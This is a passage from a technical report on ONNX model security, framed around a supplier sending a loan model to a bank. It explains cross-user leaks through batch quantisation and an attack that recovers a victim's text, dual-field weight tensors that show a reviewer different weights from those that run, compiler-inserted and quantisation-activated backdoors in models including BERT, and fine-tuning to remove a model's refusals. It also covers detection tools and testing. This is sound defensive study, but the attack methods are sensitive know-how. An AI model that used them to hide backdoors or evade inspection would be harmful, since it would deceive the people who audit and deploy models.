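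scale = (max(0, largest value) − min(0, smallest value)) / 255

If no value is negative, the subtracted term is 0. Each number x then becomes the integer round(x / scale), and multiplying that integer by the scale gives an approximation of x.

Suppose user A's row contains 0.31 and 0.33, and the batch has no negative numbers and a maximum of 1. Now suppose user B's row contains a 10 instead.

| Largest value in the batch | Scale | 0.31 becomes | 0.33 becomes |
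|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0039 | 79, or about 0.310 | 84, or about 0.329 |
| 10 | 0.0392 | 8, or about 0.314 | 8, or about 0.314 |

User A's two numbers were different and are now the same, although A's input has not changed. A doesn't see these rounded values, but the model uses them to compute A's scores. If A has sent the same input before and now gets different scores, A can infer that someone else's row contained an unusually large number.

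This one observation is only a clue to B's figure, because a largest value of 20 or 40 would also have turned both of A's numbers into about 0.314. A model with many layers leaks more, because it may compute a new scale at each layer and B's data can affect all of those scales.

Searching a file for the name DynamicQuantizeLinear would not find every such leak, because ONNX also defines that operator as a sequence of simpler standard operators, including ReduceMin and ReduceMax, which find the smallest and largest values. A graph that used this sequence would compute the same shared scale.

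PyTorch users had already encountered this behaviour as an accuracy problem. In *Dynamic Quantization produces inconsistent outputs*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, someone explains that the inconsistency is expected because the software uses every element of the tensor to find the range. They also warn that outliers can make the rounding much worse.

### Recovering text from rounding errors

*Quantamination* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) turns the accidental leak into an attack on unaltered models. The attacker's request shares a batch of two with the victim's. At each step, the attacker records the log probability of the most likely next token in their own answer. This number varies slightly with the token the model is processing for the victim.

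The attacker then reruns the model with their own token beside each possible victim token, stopping when the result matches the recorded number to within one millionth. They use the language model's predictions to decide which tokens to try first. After finding one token, they move on to the next.

The researchers tried this on three small language models, with secret texts of up to 20 tokens and a limit of four hours for each text:

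| Model | Secret text | Runs finished, out of 100 | Tokens recovered | Average guesses per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M | Children's stories | 100 | 100% | 424 |
| TinyStories-1M | WikiText | 12 | 99.6% | 8,095 |
| TinyStories-1M | AG News | 8 | 100% | 7,489 |
| Pythia-70M | WikiText | 96 | 99.6% | 1,343 |
| SmolLM2-135M | WikiText | 88 | 100% | 985 |

Guessing in random order would take about 25,000 tries per token. The recovery rates leave out the runs that hit the time limit, so the second and third rows describe only the easiest texts. Foerster and colleagues consider those rows unrealistic. The attack recovers text while the model is generating the victim's answer, and a model trained on children's stories would not normally write news.

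Recovering an image was harder unless the attacker already had a copy. The team used 10,000 test pictures of handwritten digits and three image classifiers. With a carefully chosen attacker input, they identified the victim's exact picture in all ten trials on each classifier. When they removed that picture from the list of candidates and guessed only which digit it showed, they were right 10% to 16% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. An attacker who wanted a loan applicant's figures would similarly need a list of likely combinations to test.

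The experiments prove that the leak can expose text, but they do not show anyone stealing it from a public service. The attacker has to know which model is running, and the experiments used only two requests per batch. Foerster and colleagues suggest that in a larger batch the attacker could fill every other place with identical requests, but that requires some luck with the server's batching. A real service would also add noise. When they sent one prompt to a commercially hosted Llama model 20 times, the log probabilities varied even with the temperature set to 0 to switch off random choices. That variation could hide the signal, which the attacker must match to within a millionth.

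ONNX Runtime's `quantize_dynamic()` function uses one activation scale per tensor by default, according to Foerster and colleagues. One quantisation mode in vLLM, a popular server for language models, does the same. Using a separate scale for each token removes this leak, because each token belongs to only one user. Fixed scales chosen before deployment also remove it, but they adapt less well to unusual inputs.

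### The Batch Isolation Checker

Küchler and colleagues also built a tool, the Batch Isolation Checker, that tries to prove that an ONNX graph keeps users apart. It does not look for suspicious nodes or guess at triggers. It works out whose data could influence each number in the output, in three steps:

1. It gives each user in the batch a label and attaches that label to every number in the user's input. Weights and other constants get a neutral label.
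2. It follows the labels through the graph. Every tensor has a shadow tensor of the same shape, which holds labels instead of data, and a rule for each operator determines the labels of its outputs.
3. It compares the labels on the model's output with the ones that should be there. User 1's row should depend only on user 1.

Recording every user who influenced a number would take a lot of computing resources, because 100 users can form 2¹⁰⁰ different combinations. The checker therefore keeps only the lowest and highest label. If they are equal, one user influenced the number, and if they differ, at least two did. The verdict is the same for two users as for more.

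Each entry in a shadow tensor therefore consists of a lowest label, a highest label and a set of flags F, which can mark a value as random. When an operator combines two numbers, the checker combines their entries:

(F, a, b) ⋆ (G, c, d) = (F ∪ G, min(a, c), max(b, d))

The neutral entry is (∅, +∞, −∞), which leaves any other entry unchanged. For example, min(1, +∞) and max(1, −∞) are both 1.

In the loan example, let applicant A have label 1 and applicant B label 2. Leaving out the flags, which are empty here, the rule gives:

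| Operation | Entries combined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add a bias to one of A's numbers | (1, 1) and (+∞, −∞) | (1, 1) |
| Add two numbers within A's row | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Take the maximum across both rows | (1, 1) and (2, 2) | (1, 2) |

The two additions keep A's data separate. The maximum has a lowest label of 1 and a highest of 2, so it depends on both applicants. Later operations cannot remove the evidence of this mixing, because combining values can only lower the lowest label or raise the highest. If (1, 2) reaches either applicant's scores, the checker flags the model.

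DynamicQuantizeLinear has this problem when it computes a scale from the whole batch. The scale gets the entry (1, 2), and so does every number the operator rounds with it.

The checker can detect a get attack in the same way, without the trigger. The added nodes select either A's output or B's output, depending on A's prompt. The checker has to allow for both outcomes, so it gives A's row labels from both users.

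The third step compares the labels with the expected ones because equal labels can still belong to the wrong user. For example, if a graph always swapped the two rows of scores, A would receive numbers labelled (2, 2), which all come from the other user.

The checker can also raise a false alarm. If a graph added one of B's numbers to A's score and then subtracted it again, A's score would be unchanged in exact arithmetic, but its entry would still be (1, 2). A flag shows a possible route between users, and someone may still have to work out what data, if any, passes along it.

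This kind of analysis, called taint tracking, is common for ordinary software. Ordinary programs can branch and loop in so many ways that the analysis usually finds only possible leaks. An ONNX graph is more restricted, so the tool can sometimes prove that it has no leaks.

### A survey of public ONNX files

Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on models from the ONNX Community page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The page had 546 repositories on 3 May 2025. The team left out 27 because of their licences and took 1,680 model files, about 1 TB in total, from the other 519.

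| Result | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proven isolated for the sizes tested | 361 | 21.5% |
| Leak between users found | 269 | 16.0% |
| Neither | 1,050 | 62.5% |

The team traced the leaks to DynamicQuantizeLinear and described them as unintended and possibly difficult to exploit. The survey is therefore evidence of a widespread design problem rather than a planted backdoor.

A file could drop out before the final verdict because it failed the ONNX library's own checker or because the team could not give every tensor a fixed size. It could also drop out because the model did not use batching, which left nothing to isolate, or because the Batch Isolation Checker had no rule for one of the model's operators. The 1,050 files therefore include some models that may be safe and others that nobody has managed to test, so it would be wrong to add them to either of the other rows.

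The 16% is a poor estimate of how common the leak is among ONNX models in general. The team selected 8-bit integer and 16-bit floating-point versions to avoid examining every copy of a model, and DynamicQuantizeLinear appears in the 8-bit versions. One model could also contribute more than one file. Of the 630 files that received a verdict, 43% leaked, but those were the files whose sizes and operators the tool could handle.

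Examining even the largest models took less than 30 minutes on a server with 32 virtual processors. The team had to infer missing input sizes from the inputs' names and check special cases by hand. A bank examining its own model would find this easier, because its engineers know how the server arranges each batch.

### What a proof covers

The checker proves isolation only for the input sizes it tested. ONNX models often accept any number of rows, or prompts of any length, but the checker needs specific sizes before it can label every number.

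Suppose the bank checks the loan model with two applicants and then runs it with eight. The proof for two could be correct and the model could still leak data, because a hostile supplier could have added a branch that mixes rows only in larger batches. Küchler and colleagues recommend checking every variant that goes into production. The bank could reduce the number of variants by limiting its server to a few batch sizes and filling empty places with dummy rows. At up to 30 minutes each, checking ten sizes of a large model would take at most five hours.

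The checker does not support tensors whose shapes depend on user data, because they have no fixed sizes to check. For example, the operator NonZero returns the positions of all nonzero values, so the length of its output depends on what the user sent.

It also needs a correct rule for every operator. Someone can derive the rule for a standard operator from its published definition, but the rule for the company's Calibrate operator would depend on what the native library actually does. Labels that cover a single run would also miss any data the library carries over to the next run.

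The proof also assumes that the server and the runtime do what the graph specifies. Users could still receive each other's data from a graph that had passed if the server sent the second row of scores to the first applicant, or if a hostile execution provider computed something other than the stored operations. The proof does not cover timing either, so a user might still learn about another request from how long their own takes.

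## When the inspector and the runtime read different models

The Batch Isolation Checker bases its verdict on the graph it reads from the file. That verdict helps the bank only if ONNX Runtime reads the same graph and weights and then runs what it has read, and both assumptions can fail.

A parser differential occurs when two programs read different contents from the same bytes. It undermines any inspection, because a reviewer can examine one model carefully while the server runs another. A checksum doesn't help, since both programs open the same file.

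The ONNX format allows some differences between the model an inspector reads and the one a runtime executes. For example, a runtime may replace the body of a model-local function with its own implementation. An attacker can mislead a reviewer more directly by storing two versions of the same weights.

### Two sets of numbers in one tensor

An ONNX file can store a tensor's numbers in a typed field, such as `float_data`, which holds them as a list, or in `raw_data`, which holds them as a block of bytes. Unity's reference page *Class TensorProto* reproduces the ONNX schema's comment on this choice.

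Nothing in the encoding stops a file from filling both. Suppose someone did this to B2, the last pair of biases in the toy model, and layer2 computes (−2.0, 1.5) for an applicant before it adds them:

| Field | Biases | Scores | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `float_data` | (0, 0) | (−2.0, 1.5) | Refuse |
| `raw_data` | (10, 0) | (8.0, 1.5) | Approve |

A reviewer whose program reads `float_data` would see two harmless zeros. A runtime that uses `raw_data` would approve this applicant and most others.

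ONNX's rule against filling more than one value field in a tensor is weaker than it could be, because it comes from a schema comment. The prose specification requires each attribute to have only one value but has no such rule for tensors. Under the specification, schema comments are aids to reading, and the prose takes precedence if the two conflict. They don't conflict here, but developers could still disagree about whether a program has to reject a tensor with two filled fields.

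### The two-field report

An unreviewed report published on Hugging Face in 2026, *ONNX dual-data-field backdoor*, claims that a file can pass the ONNX checker with different weights in `float_data` and `raw_data`. Its example is a 602-byte classifier that labels content as safe or unsafe. Someone who reads `float_data` finds ordinary-looking weights between −4.14 and 4.60, averaging about 0.054. ONNX Runtime instead uses `raw_data`, whose 64 bytes encode 16 weights of −50.

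The researcher tried five safe inputs and five unsafe ones, and the model labelled all ten as safe. ONNX Runtime gave no warning, even at its most detailed logging level. The tests used ONNX library 1.21.0 and ONNX Runtime 1.26.0.

The checker rejects an ordinary initializer with both fields filled, although ONNX Runtime loads it. The alleged gap involves model-local functions, whose attributes can have tensors as default values. According to the report, the checker examines tensors in the main graph and its subgraphs but skips these defaults. ONNX Runtime later replaces the function call with the function's own nodes, and the unchecked tensor becomes an ordinary weight.

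In the report's results, `numpy_helper.to_array`, the ONNX library's own function for turning a tensor into an array, returns −50 for every weight, the same value ONNX Runtime uses. A reviewer who inspected the file with it would see the weights that actually run, though not the second set, so the report overstates the risk when it warns that this function could mislead a reviewer. Only a program that reads `float_data` directly gets the wrong weights.

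Calling the example a "backdoor" is also an overstatement, because it has no trigger. It labels every input as safe, so one test with a known unsafe input would expose it. Subtler weights might be harder to notice, but the researcher did not try any.

The researcher submitted the finding to huntr, which collects reports of flaws in AI software. In June 2026 the report still described it as under assessment. Huntr had rejected an earlier submission about the checker, but it concerned tensors with too little data, so that rejection is not evidence against this claim.

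When the report appeared, ONNX Runtime already had a related check, added in March 2026 in *Add validation of onnx::TensorProto data size before allocation*, that compares the amount of data in a tensor with its declared shape. A size check alone would not catch this problem, because both sets of weights can be the right size. The report proposes that ONNX Runtime reject any tensor with more than one filled value field, which would also protect people who never run the checker. For now, the claim rests on one person's tests with a library version that 1.22.0 has since replaced.

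### Changes after inspection

Even if the reviewer and the runtime read the same contents, the runtime rarely executes the graph exactly as the file stores it. A deep-learning compiler goes further and turns the graph into code for particular hardware. According to *NNSmith* (2022), a paper about testing such compilers, the compiler first converts the ONNX graph into its own internal format, then rewrites it to run faster. Bugs can occur in both stages, but those in the rewriting are generally harder to identify.

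Some of this rewriting is constant folding, which ONNX Runtime also does when it loads a model. Operator fusion combines several nodes into one, and it can change weights as well as structure. Suppose a layer computes 2x + 1, and a batch-normalisation node then subtracts 3, divides by 4, multiplies by 10 and adds 0.5. Together they compute

10·((2x + 1) − 3)/4 + 0.5 = 5x − 4.5

The compiler can replace both nodes with a single layer that has a weight of 5 and a bias of −4.5, although neither number appears in the file.

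In exact arithmetic, the fused layer gives the same answer for every x, but computers round their results, so the order of operations can change the answer. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 leaves 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Most differences are far smaller, but they can build up over many layers.

These steps usually happen on the recipient's side, so the bank can at least keep the original graph for comparison. A supplier who delivers a precompiled node has already carried them out, and the bank may never see the original graph.

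### Testing the ONNX Optimizer

The ONNX Optimizer, which is separate from the optimiser inside ONNX Runtime, rewrites an ONNX model and saves the result as a new file. In *DiTOX*, Louloudakis and Rajan (2025) tested whether the new file still gives the same answers, using a tool they originally called OODTE. They tested 130 models from ONNX's public collection, though *ShadowLogic* incorrectly reports more than 500.

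For each model, the tool ran the original and the optimised version in ONNX Runtime on the same data and compared the outputs. If they differed, it applied the optimiser's 47 rewriting steps one at a time to find the step responsible.

| Type of model | Tested | Outputs changed |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 93 | 28 (30.1%) |
| Object detection and segmentation | 30 | 5 (16.7%) |
| Text | 7 | 1, by less than 0.001% |
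| All | 130 | 34 (26.2%) |

Under the default settings, 12 models (9.2%) either crashed the optimiser or came out invalid. Across all 47 steps, the number rose to 31, but the documentation already warned that some of the extra steps do not fully follow the ONNX format.

The changes in output were mostly less serious than one would expect from the percentages. The top result stayed the same for every classifier, and only lower-ranked results differed. The largest difference, in one version of ResNet-50, affected 2% of top-five results and 13% of top-ten results. For half of the twelve affected types of classifier, the top-ten difference was 0.02%, or about one image in a test set of 5,500.

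Louloudakis and Rajan treat all these differences as faults because the optimiser does not change the numeric precision. That seems too strict, because reordering operations can change the rounding even when the precision stays the same. Two nearly equal scores near the bottom of a top-ten list could therefore swap places without a bug.

The optimised YOLOv3 object detectors usually named the right objects but sometimes drew the boxes around them in the wrong place. The average overlap with the original boxes was 84.81%, measured as the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. An accuracy test that checked only labels would miss the misplaced boxes.

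The researchers traced the changed labels to two causes. The optimiser silently moved some old models to a newer version of the file format, and the step that should merge batch normalisation into a convolution sometimes produced several nodes instead of one. They found 15 bugs, 14 of them previously unreported, and the optimiser's developers acknowledged the reports. The models used opsets 7 to 12, so the failure rates may not apply to models exported today.

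Similar problems occur in other tools. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) built test models from patterns in the developers' tests and found previously unknown optimisation bugs in ONNX Runtime and TVM, an open-source compiler. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) studied tools that convert models to ONNX. In about a third of the past failures it examined, the converted model behaved differently from the original, and the same happened to 6% of the models it tested. The converters' own test models had little in common with the affected ones, which may be why developers had missed the problem.

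### A backdoor from the compiler

Those failures were accidents, but Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) showed in *ImpNet* that an attacker can also use a compiler to add a backdoor deliberately. They assumed the attacker controls the compiler, or at least the part that produces code for one kind of hardware. This could happen if the victim installed a compiler without checking its source code, or if the compiler's developers accepted a malicious optimisation from an outside contributor. The victim could also download a model that the attacker had already compiled.

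The team altered TVM to add a trigger detector to each model and a path that replaced the normal output when the detector fired. The toy backdoor with its five extra nodes has the same basic design, but here the extra logic appears only during compilation. If the bank compiled a clean loan model with such a compiler, the ONNX file could pass every inspection and the server would still run a backdoored model.

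In the team's tests, the backdoor worked on every triggered input, did not reduce accuracy on clean inputs, and had a negligible effect on speed. The trigger was a pattern of repeated values, chosen to be rare enough that ordinary test data would not contain it. The image version involved 300 yes-or-no choices, so there were 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, far too many to search.

The text version was much weaker. It depended on the spacing of seven words, with nine possible distances for each, which gives

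9⁷ = 4,782,969 patterns

The pattern did not appear anywhere in Wikipedia, so a normal test would almost certainly miss it. But a defender who knew the form of the trigger and could test 100 patterns per second would test every possible pattern in a little over 13 hours. Clifford and colleagues describe this version as enough to stop a casual defender, a more modest claim than the paper's general description of the backdoor as undetectable from outside.

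They also looked for the backdoor in a compiled copy of the language model BERT, using software that turns machine code back into readable code. The backdoor had added three function calls and about 600 lines to a section of 12,000 lines, in a model with tens of thousands of lines. They concluded that someone who knew exactly what to look for might find it, but that inspecting compiled models is not a reliable defence in general.

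A digital signature would not solve the problem, because it shows who approved a compiled model, not whether that person's compiler could be trusted. Adding slight noise to an image could break this particular trigger. The team therefore suggests running the model twice, once with noise and once without, and checking whether the answers are completely different. This doubles the computation, and the team expects that an attacker could design a trigger that survives the noise.

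The experiment used TVM, not ONNX Runtime, though the team argues that any machine-learning compiler could carry such a backdoor. The 2025 survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* still uses ImpNet as a leading example of a compiler attack. It mentions forensic scans that found tampered export tools had added dormant subgraphs while writing ONNX or TensorFlow files. Its claims are more tentative about models in public collections that a commercial scanner flagged as suspicious, because no public analysis has shown that anyone can activate their dormant branches. As a defence, *ProCerDCL* (2026) proposes a probabilistic way to verify a compiler's optimisations without relying on its internal code.

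### Rounding, bugs and attacks

A difference between the original model and the converted one can have several causes, and they tend to leave different signs:

| Cause | Example | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding | Fusion changes the order of calculations | Tiny changes on many inputs, which matter mainly when two scores are close |
| Software bug | The ONNX Optimizer mishandles batch normalisation | A crash, an invalid file, or wrong outputs for some models and inputs |
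| Malicious compiler | ImpNet adds a detector and a second output | No change on ordinary inputs, and the attacker's chosen result on triggered ones |

These signs are only a guide, because an attacker can exploit ordinary rounding. Clifford and colleagues cite earlier work by Ma and colleagues on backdoors that stay dormant while a model has full-precision weights and become active when someone quantises it. The quantisation software is not malicious or faulty; the attacker has chosen weights that behave differently once rounded. If the bank tested only the full-precision file and then quantised it to save memory, it would have tested the model while the backdoor was dormant.

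### Comparing outputs before and after conversion

The usual way to check a conversion is differential testing, which means running both versions on the same inputs and comparing the results. Apache TVM's tests, for example, run each ONNX model in both ONNX Runtime and TVM on random inputs, and raise an error if the outputs differ by more than a set tolerance.

A common test accepts a new output y′ if it is close enough to the original y:

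|y′ − y| ≤ a + r·|y|

Here a is an absolute tolerance and r is a relative one. One version of the TVM test defaults to a = 0.00001 and r = 0.0000001. For a loan score of 1.5, this allows a difference of about 0.00001, so 1.500005 passes and 1.5001 fails. A looser tolerance could hide a bug, while a stricter one could reject harmless rounding. According to the TVM code, some operators vary more than others, so one setting may not suit every model.

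The bank should compare decisions as well as scores. Suppose the original model gives an applicant (1.000002, 1.000000) and the converted one gives (1.000000, 1.000002). Both differences are well within the tolerance, but the decision has changed from approval to refusal. This would matter less if the bank had a person review all applicants with nearly equal scores.

If the two versions agree on n randomly chosen applications, the bank can be about 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than 3/n of similar applications, or 0.03% when n is 10,000. This is useful evidence against common conversion bugs, provided that future applicants resemble those in the test.

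Matching outputs on 10,000 applications are almost no evidence against a rare trigger. ImpNet would match the original model's output on all of them and still give the attacker's answer on the next one if that one contained the trigger.

Metamorphic testing has the same weakness. It changes a model in a way that should not affect its answers, for instance by adding zero to a layer's output, then compiles both versions and compares their outputs. This can reveal an optimiser that mishandles the extra node, but a malicious compiler would put the same backdoor into both versions, so their outputs would still match.

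Comparison also cannot find a fault that was there from the start. If the company had already added the five-node backdoor to the ONNX file, a faithful conversion would preserve it, and the two versions would agree even on triggered inputs. The two-field tensor could also go undetected if both tests used ONNX Runtime, because both would read `raw_data`. Using the weights the reviewer saw to calculate a few scores separately would reveal the mismatch.

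For decisions that justify the cost, the bank could keep comparing after deployment by running every real application through both the compiled model and the original ONNX file in a different engine. If only the compiled model had a backdoor, their outputs would differ when the attacker used the trigger, and the bank could hold the loan until someone had looked at it. The bank would have to pay for two runs per application, and the comparison would not reveal a backdoor that both engines shared.

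## What a recipient can read from the file

The loan company also takes a risk when it delivers the model. The bank needs the whole graph and all 26 parameters to run it, so an unencrypted ONNX file contains everything required to copy the model, study it or train it further.

Phone apps put many more people in the bank's position, because anyone who installs an app can look for a model inside it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI on mobile devices, describes a tool that unpacks apps and searches for the file extensions used by machine-learning frameworks. According to *NeuroDeX* (2025), a paper on decompiling models, Sun and colleagues found that 41% of machine-learning apps did nothing to protect their models.

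### Opening the file

The ONNX project suggests two tools for looking inside a model. Netron, a graphical viewer, draws the nodes and their connections, and `protoc`, which comes with Protocol Buffers, prints the contents as text. ONNX's Python toolkit for editing models records which node produces each value and which nodes use it, so a short program can trace the scores S back to the input X.

In the toy model, the bank would find an input of shape [N,3], an output of shape [N,2], three nodes and four initializers. Every ONNX model must declare the names, types and number of dimensions of its main inputs and outputs. Shapes for intermediate values are optional, but shape inference can often recover them.

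Each tensor also has a number format, which can be an integer or floating-point type from 4 to 64 bits, so the recipient can see whether the supplier has quantised the weights. The file stores the exact values.

The weights may be in a second file. *torch.onnx* (2025), the documentation for PyTorch's ONNX exporter, lists separate storage as the default. Someone with only the `.onnx` file would see the name and shape of every externally stored weight, but not its values.

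How much a recipient can learn from a weight depends on the model. In a linear model with three inputs, the weights show directly which inputs raise the score and by how much, but a single weight in a large neural network means very little by itself.

### Counting a language model's parameters

A recipient can work out how large a model is from the shapes of its matrices alone. For example, a language model might have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Its embedding, a table that turns each token into a list of 2,048 numbers, would be a 32,000×2,048 matrix. The model might also have 24 blocks, each with four 2,048×2,048 matrices for attention, which combines information from different tokens. Each block would also have two feed-forward matrices, which expand each token's list to 8,192 numbers and shrink it back to 2,048.

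| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 32,000 × 2,048 | 65,536,000 |
| Attention in one block | 4 × 2,048 × 2,048 | 16,777,216 |
| Feed-forward matrices in one block | 2 × 2,048 × 8,192 | 33,554,432 |
| All 24 blocks | 24 × 50,331,648 | 1,207,959,552 |
| Whole model | 65,536,000 + 1,207,959,552 | 1,273,495,552 |

The model has about 1.27 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up 2.55 GB. That exceeds the 2 GB limit for a single ONNX file, so the supplier would have to use external data.

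This total assumes that the model reuses the embedding at the end to compute a score for each possible token. The recipient can check whether the same initializer feeds both the lookup at the start and the multiplication at the end. A separate output matrix would bring the total to 1.34 billion parameters and 2.68 GB. An exporter might also store a transposed copy of the embedding, which would make the file larger without adding independent parameters.

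The calculation ignores small terms such as biases and normalisation weights. Two normalisation layers per block, plus one at the end of the model, each with 2,048 weights, would add 100,352 parameters, less than 0.01% of the total.

The matrices don't show how many attention heads the model has. An attention layer splits its 2,048 numbers into groups, called heads, and processes each group separately. With either 16 heads of 128 numbers or 32 heads of 64, the four matrices are 2,048×2,048 and the parameter count is the same.

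To find the number of attention heads, the recipient has to find where the graph splits attention into heads. This is usually a Reshape node, and a target shape ending in 16, 128 means 16 heads of 128 numbers. If the file uses one operator for the whole attention calculation, the number of heads may be an attribute of that node. The recipient can check the head size against the constant that multiplies the attention scores. In standard attention, this is 1 divided by the square root of the head size, which is about 0.088 for heads of 128 numbers and 0.125 for heads of 64.

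### Names, labels and preprocessing

Recipients may learn something from a file's text even though much of it has no effect on the results. Besides the name and version of the export tool, the file should include the model's domain, a reversed internet name that identifies the responsible organisation. Graphs, nodes, values and attributes can all have documentation strings, and the bank can learn more from a layer called `fraud_penalty` than from one called `layer2`. All of this text is easy to falsify, so the bank should treat it only as a clue.

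One ordinary use of these fields is to track which model was in production at a particular time. Microsoft suggests this in *plot_metadata.py*, an example program for ONNX Runtime that reads the fields from a small classifier.

The file can also contain class labels. ONNX-ML, a variant of ONNX for older statistical methods, has classifiers that can store their labels as attributes. If the loan company used a classifier with the labels "approve", "refuse" and "refer to fraud team", the bank would learn about a fraud check that the company may never have mentioned.

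A recipient can read preprocessing steps inside the graph just as easily. Suppose the model subtracts 38,400 from an applicant's income and divides the result by 12,100. If the company scaled its inputs in the usual way, those constants are the mean and standard deviation of income in its training data.

Other settings may end up in the file by accident. PyTorch's exporter turns tensor arguments into model inputs but hard-codes any others. If the company's code took a cut-off score of 0.62 as an ordinary Python number, that number could become a constant in the graph. The exporter also fixes each input dimension at the size used in the example input, unless the developer marks that dimension as flexible. A limit of 512 tokens might therefore come from the example input rather than the model itself.

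In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) found similar traces in Core ML, Apple's own model format. They examined 1,137 model files and related items from Apple's operating systems. All 166 models stored in one newer form contained internal build labels. These labels could distinguish otherwise identical copies. For example, three Apple TV models had the same weight files as their counterparts on other devices and differed only in the label. Apple decided that the leak did not cross a security boundary.

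The team also reported that 368 of the 1,137 items exposed their weights without encryption. These include 281 files of raw 32-bit numbers, totalling 370 MiB. However, 43 of those files, which hold more than half of the data, passed the test only because of samples in which every number was the same. A stricter test left 238 files and 177 MiB.

### Source-code traces from PyTorch

PyTorch's current exporter adds much more detailed information. According to PyTorch's *torch.export-based ONNX Exporter* (2025), it labels each node with the following, to help developers find the code that produced it:

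- the names of the classes and methods that led to the operation
- a text version of the original PyTorch operation and its arguments
- where available, a stack trace with the source file's name, the line number and the line of code itself

In PyTorch's example, the stack trace includes the file name `simpleadd.py`, line 7 and the code `return torch.add(x, y)`. The exporter also records each weight's original name, such as `fc1.weight`, and adds a description of the model's inputs and outputs to the graph. This exporter has been the default since PyTorch 2.9, and its documented options do not include a way to leave this information out.

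An older exporter caused a similar problem. In *Is it possible to not save metadata when exporting?*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, a developer found lines like this in a finished model:

`/Users/username/Documents/spotRotated/nn_arch/classifierV2.py(46): forward`

The developer seems to have replaced the real user name before posting, but the path still reveals the project's name, its folder layout and that the classifier had reached a second version. Other lines show that the developer used Python 3.11 in a Miniconda environment.

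That exporter normally removed source locations. fatcat-z, in *[ONNX] Remove strip_doc_string param from torch.onnx.export() function*, explains that a change to PyTorch tied this removal to the `verbose` option, so turning on detailed logging also kept the locations in the file. This may have happened in the forum case. The current exporter's documentation describes `verbose` only as a logging option, so turning it off may not remove the traces.

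Another exporter, jax2onnx, stores stack traces only if a developer enables them, according to its *stacktrace metadata* documentation. The lighter setting records where in the code each call was made, and the fuller one adds complete Python traces.

### Removing the traces

The `ClearMetadataAndDocStringPass` function in ONNX's editing toolkit doesn't clear all of a model's metadata and documentation strings, although it is described as doing so. It leaves the metadata attached to individual values in place, and a comment in its source code marks clearing the model's own metadata as an unresolved question.

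| Information | Where the file stores it | Cleared? |
|---|---|---|
| Source lines, file names and class names | Node metadata | Yes |
| Description of inputs and outputs | Graph metadata | Yes |
| Original weight names, such as `fc1.weight` | Value metadata | No |
| Current names of nodes, weights and other values | Name fields | No |
| Producer, version, author and model description | Model fields | No |

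A company that runs only this function will remove the source code but may leave names that describe the design. It also has to clear the metadata on the model and its values, then replace any revealing names. The toolkit's `rename_values()` function can rename many values at once and update the list of initializers to match. `NameFixPass` won't replace revealing names, since ONNX describes it as a way to make names unique.

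Input and output names need more care. The bank's program reads an output called S, so the company can't rename it without telling the bank. After cleaning the file, the company should search it for user names, folder paths and project names, and check that the model still gives the same scores.

Cleaning removes information about the people and code behind a model. The operators, shapes and weights have to stay, or the bank couldn't run it.

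### What white-box access allows

White-box access means knowing a model's graph and weights, and its simplest use is to copy the model. A recipient can duplicate the file and get exactly the same model. Someone without the file can try to imitate the model by sending it many inputs and training another model on the outputs, but the result is usually only an approximation.

According to *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of attacks, people who have imitated a model can analyse the imitation offline, fine-tune it for harmful purposes and use it outside the original service's access controls and usage limits. All of this applies at least as much to an exact copy. A contract may forbid these uses, but nothing in a plain ONNX file prevents them.

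Fine-tuning lets the bank adapt the loan model to its own customers without paying for a new one. Fine-tuning could also change a language model's behaviour, for instance by making it stop refusing certain requests.

The weights also let the recipient compute the gradient of an output with respect to the input, which shows how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. Suppose an applicant's approval score is 0.6 below their refusal score, and the gradient shows that each extra unit of the third feature narrows the gap by 0.3. Adding two units would make the scores equal, provided no value entering the ReLU changed sign.

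A person who can only send queries could estimate this gradient by changing the three features one at a time. For a colour image of 224×224 pixels, which has 150,528 input numbers, the same method would take about 150,000 queries per estimate. Someone who has the weights can compute the whole gradient with one backward pass through the network.

An attacker can follow the gradient to find small changes to an input that make a model give the wrong answer. The bank can use the same method to find weaknesses before its applicants do, which is one legitimate reason to want white-box access.

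### Conversion back to a trainable model

An engine built only for inference doesn't compute gradients, so a recipient who wants to fine-tune a delivered model or attack it efficiently usually has to convert it back into a model that a training framework can handle.

In *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested how difficult this is. They searched 173,905 Android apps and extracted 244 models in TensorFlow Lite (TFLite), a format for phones that gives no access to gradients. They then converted each model from TFLite to ONNX with one existing tool, and from ONNX to PyTorch with another.

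Only 16 models made it through. The team then wrote REOM, a program that repairs the ONNX graph between the two conversions, and the number rose to 226, or 92.6%. REOM makes three main kinds of repair:

- **Quantised weights.** It converts stored integers back to ordinary numbers with the formula weight = (integer − zero point) × scale. With a zero point of 128 and a scale of 0.02, a stored 153 becomes 0.5.
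- **Operators without gradients.** It replaces them with simpler operators that PyTorch can train. For example, it rewrites quantisation as a division, an addition and a limit on the range.
- **Unknown operators.** It looks for a standard operator with a similar name, substitutes it and compares the outputs on 100 random inputs. If they are close enough, it keeps the substitute.

Guessing from names worked for only 6 of the 24 models with unknown operators, and the other 18 failures all involved custom or deprecated operators. The team could have counted every model as converted by accepting any difference in output up to 100, but the converted models might have behaved nothing like the originals.

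The successful conversions were close copies. On nine image classifiers, their accuracy differed from the originals' by at most 1.36 percentage points. Some of that difference arose because the originals mostly calculated with 8-bit numbers and the copies with 32-bit ones.

Zhou and colleagues then used the copies' gradients to make altered pictures and tried those pictures on the original models. For comparison, they made altered pictures with similar public models that they had fine-tuned for the same tasks. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the nine classifiers for one attack method:

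| Size of the change to the picture | Using the converted copy | Using a similar public model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.6% to 89.0% | 0% to 4.6% |
| 0.1 | 14.8% to 96.1% | 0.2% to 19.6% |
| 1.0 | 96.3% to 100% | 2.0% to 41.4% |

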